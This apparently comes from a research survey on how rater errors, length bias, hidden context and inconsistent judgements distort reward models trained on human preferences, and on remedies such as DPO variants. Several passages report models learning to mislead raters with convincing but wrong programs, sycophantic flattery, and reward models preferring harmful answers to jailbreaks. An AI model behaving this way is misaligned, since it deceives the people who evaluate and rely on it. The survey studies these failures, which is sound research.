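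Longer answers can also be worse. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that language models make more factual errors in longer answers, mainly because they run out of facts and add speculative details. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that the preferred answers were systematically longer and that preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety. A reward model fitted to those choices would reward a medical assistant for less safe answers.

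In comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues found that raters were also more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports this result and adds that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Raters' preferences may not fully explain why models become more agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) says it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

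Training a language model on human preferences can change how often people misjudge its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged whether a model's programs were correct. Their error rate was 31.3% before RLHF and 45.7% after it, because the programs had become more convincing but not more correct. A noise term fitted to the raters' judgements before training would have underestimated their errors afterwards, since training favours wrong answers that people judge to be correct.

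A Google DeepMind report, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), suggests that raters who are tired or can't evaluate an answer may assume that longer is better. Hurry alone may not cause serious errors. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (2025), Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt told workers to spend only 30 to 60 seconds on each comparison. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on these comparisons, using 1,000 per round for each training method, and the results looked most like those of simulations with reliable comparisons. They conclude that answers to everyday instructions are still fairly easy to compare under time pressure.

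The results were worse when the supervisor lacked the ability to judge. Ye and colleagues used small language models as stand-ins for people supervising work that is too hard for them. The small models supplied example answers and comparisons for training a larger model on problems in mathematics and programming. DPO produced little or no improvement. When the penalty for changing the larger model was weak, it learned the supervisor's errors. When the penalty was strong, it couldn't change enough to correct the errors it had already learned from the examples. Ye and colleagues got better results by using the comparisons to decide which examples to replace, and then retraining the model from scratch.

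### When the data omit something that affected the choice

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model. In their example, a chatbot that advises students on applying to college can mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of the students come from richer families and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grants is worth 1.2 units per student on average, but 80% of the students prefer answers that leave them out. The reward model learns to score those answers higher, because the comparisons record which answer each student preferred but not how much it mattered to them.

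Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what the standard fit computes in such cases. Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, it ranks answers by their *Borda count*:

B(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

where n is the number of possible answers. This is roughly how often an answer beats a randomly chosen alternative. Borda count is also a voting rule, and it has a known weakness, which is that voters can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Raters who know how developers will use their choices have the same incentive.

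Human error can be hidden context too. A list of the flats that the flat-hunter accepted and refused doesn't record whether she thought about damp. If she thinks about it at one viewing in four, she will choose a cheap, damp flat over a more expensive, dry one three times out of four, and the fitted model will rank the damp flat higher.

The standard fit ranks options by their average value if the hidden factor adds the same kind of random noise to every option. That condition fails if most of people's misjudgements are about damp flats or long answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

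To test this, they used a public dataset of paired answers. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, without indicating which standard the raters had applied. Then they tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

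| Reward model | Judgements used | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. The range is wide where raters' choices conflict. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its range about halved the rate of harmful preferences compared with the standard model, and agreement on helpfulness fell by two percentage points.

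The width of the range shows that raters' choices conflict, but not which choices to trust. Using the low end works here because most people would rather have a chatbot that is sometimes too cautious than one that helps with crimes. The researchers supplied that normative assumption themselves. The method also can't detect a mistake that all the raters make, because their choices then agree.

### Giving the raters' errors their own term

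Ferrara and colleagues try to remove errors that raters share. They name a feature of answers that may sway raters, such as length, and give each rater k an adjustable bias θₖ towards it. The rater then chooses as if the score of answer a were

r(a) + θₖ · δ(a)

where δ(a) is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the biases and the language model together, so the bias term can absorb choices that would otherwise have raised the reward for length.

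In one test, they signed the answers with first names associated with women or men and with black or white people. Sixty simulated raters, most of them biased towards certain names, then compared the answers. At first, a small model signed with a woman's name half the time. DPO raised this to 96%, while the new method raised it to about 55%. Across two features and two model sizes, the new method removed between 81% and 95% of the shift caused by DPO. With the real raters, it removed about half of the added length.

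However, Ferrara and colleagues proved that comparisons reveal only how biased the raters are relative to one another. Suppose length is worth nothing and two raters have biases of 1.5 and 0.5 towards it. They would make the same choices if length were worth 1 and their biases were 0.5 and −0.5. The keyboard buyer's offers were ambiguous in the same way.

In the experiments, the starting point of training determined the result. The biases started at zero, and the language model roughly kept its original rate of using the feature. A developer could choose a different target, such as equal use of men's and women's names. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision, which the labels do not determine. They suggest estimating the shared bias from a few judgements by raters known to be unbiased, but someone would have to decide which raters are unbiased.

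A developer also has to name every feature that matters. Ferrara and colleagues tried an older correction for length at its published strength. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the share with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, rose from 58% in the original model to 70%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a general problem in which correcting one bias shifts the pressure to another. It also cites work in which removing the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

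Some methods don't need a list of features. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each recorded choice is correct while training the language model, and gives doubtful choices less influence. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1:

P(recorded choice) = w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

p is the probability that the rater's true preference matches the recorded choice. At w = 1 the method is ordinary DPO, at w = ½ the comparison has no effect, and at w = 0 the method treats the choice as the reverse of what the rater wanted. The formula can therefore represent a rater who is consistently wrong. But someone still needs a reason to set w near 0, and if nearly all raters favour the long answer, their agreement makes each choice look more reliable.

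Extra information about the raters may help. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how likely a rater's choice is to match their true preference, given what they know and can judge. The resulting reward models put more weight on factual correctness. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses response times as well as choices, based on a psychological model in which people decide faster when their preference is stronger. This extracts more information from each choice, but a quick choice may not reflect a strong preference if the rater just picked the longer answer at a glance. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that the same rater's choices shift systematically during a session.

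### Asking a language model what was a mistake

Perhaps nobody needs to specify the noise term by hand. Centaur predicts people's choices without marking any of them as mistakes, but a general language model has also learned from apologies, complaints and advice columns in which people say what they regret. It may have learned from these how people distinguish their mistakes from what they wanted. Such a model might well suggest that the flat-hunter had overlooked the damp if told that she took a damp flat after a ten-minute viewing.

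Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested a version of this idea. They had one language model judge how likely it was that each recorded choice reflected a cognitive bias. They used its estimate, D, to set a separate β for each comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (t − D)))

The threshold t sets how likely a bias must be before the comparison loses much of its influence, and k sets how sharply that influence drops. If the judge rates a choice as biased, β falls towards 0 and the choice has little effect on the reward model.

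The questions came from two collections designed to provoke well-known biases. A typical question describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues simulated the raters by labelling the biased answer as preferred three times out of four.

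The judges usually identified the biased answer. In the smaller collection, of 205 questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking did so in 98.0% of pairs. In the larger one, of about 29,000 cases, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, was right 82.2% of the time. A related Mistral model chose the correct answer to 42.4% of the questions before training on the simulated choices. Training with a fixed β lowered this to about 1.7%, while training with the judge's estimates raised it to 67.6%.

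With three biased choices for every correct one, the reward model favours the correct answer only if that answer's β is more than three times the biased answer's, so the judge has to distinguish clearly between the two. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, its estimates improved the trained model's accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one percentage point.

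Horter and colleagues also gave the smaller judge 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its verdicts on any bias that it consistently got the wrong way round. They used known answers to choose t and k. These steps needed far less information than a full model of human error, but the labels still had to come from outside the raters' choices.

The experiment also shows that being able to identify a mistake is different from avoiding it. One Mistral model, used as a judge, could usually pick out the biased answer, but ordinary preference training still taught a related model to give that answer almost every time. The judge's verdicts improved the trained model's answers only because the researchers built them into the training. A chatbot might likewise be able to identify a user's error and still agree with the user, if raters have rewarded agreement.

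Horter and colleagues measured the judges against known answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model agrees with people about their own mistakes. Everybody who accepts the rules of probability can agree about the Linda problem, which psychologists have written about for decades, but the flat-hunter's case has no known correct answer. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to inferring a person's aims, since its method infers what someone intended when demonstrating a task to a robot. But its designers supplied the noise term by building a model of limited rationality into the planner.

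A language model's judgement comes from people's writing and its own training, so it may share some of the raters' errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that language models acting as judges favour long answers too, though not in the same way as people. A judge with this bias could approve the choices it was supposed to discount.

Horter and colleagues accept that letting a model overrule people's choices is paternalistic. They defend their method by saying that it applies only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. This defence is much stronger for the Linda problem than for a person's choice of flat.

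### When raters disagree or have no view

A choice can be judged a mistake only by comparing it with what the person prefers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that raters often have no preference. In the PRISM dataset, they found 44 cases in which a person had rated the same exchange more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as *non-attitudes*, meaning that the rater had no real opinion. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

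They classified another 14 as preferences that the rater had made up on the spot. For example, one person scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind, so neither score has to be a mistake. These proportions don't show how common such ratings are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases for their inconsistency.

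In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer noise model couldn't handle all this, because adding parameters doesn't distinguish a rating that contains no information about values, which should be discarded, from one that depends on the wording of the question, which may still show what the person cares about. They recommend asking some questions twice or in different words, which would identify many unstable ratings before anyone fitted a reward model to them.

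But raters can be consistent without being accurate. A rater who always prefers the longer answer would pass these tests, as would one who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". Ghafouri and colleagues also say it remains to be shown that removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

Rodemann and colleagues argue that developers should rely less on people's choices and, where they can, train AI systems on explicit principles, because people are reasonably good at stating rational principles but bad at following them. A rule of probability is enough to settle the Linda problem, but for the question about Kanye West, developers would first have to decide whether a chatbot should stay neutral about public figures. People who disagree about that will also disagree about which of the rater's two scores was the mistake.
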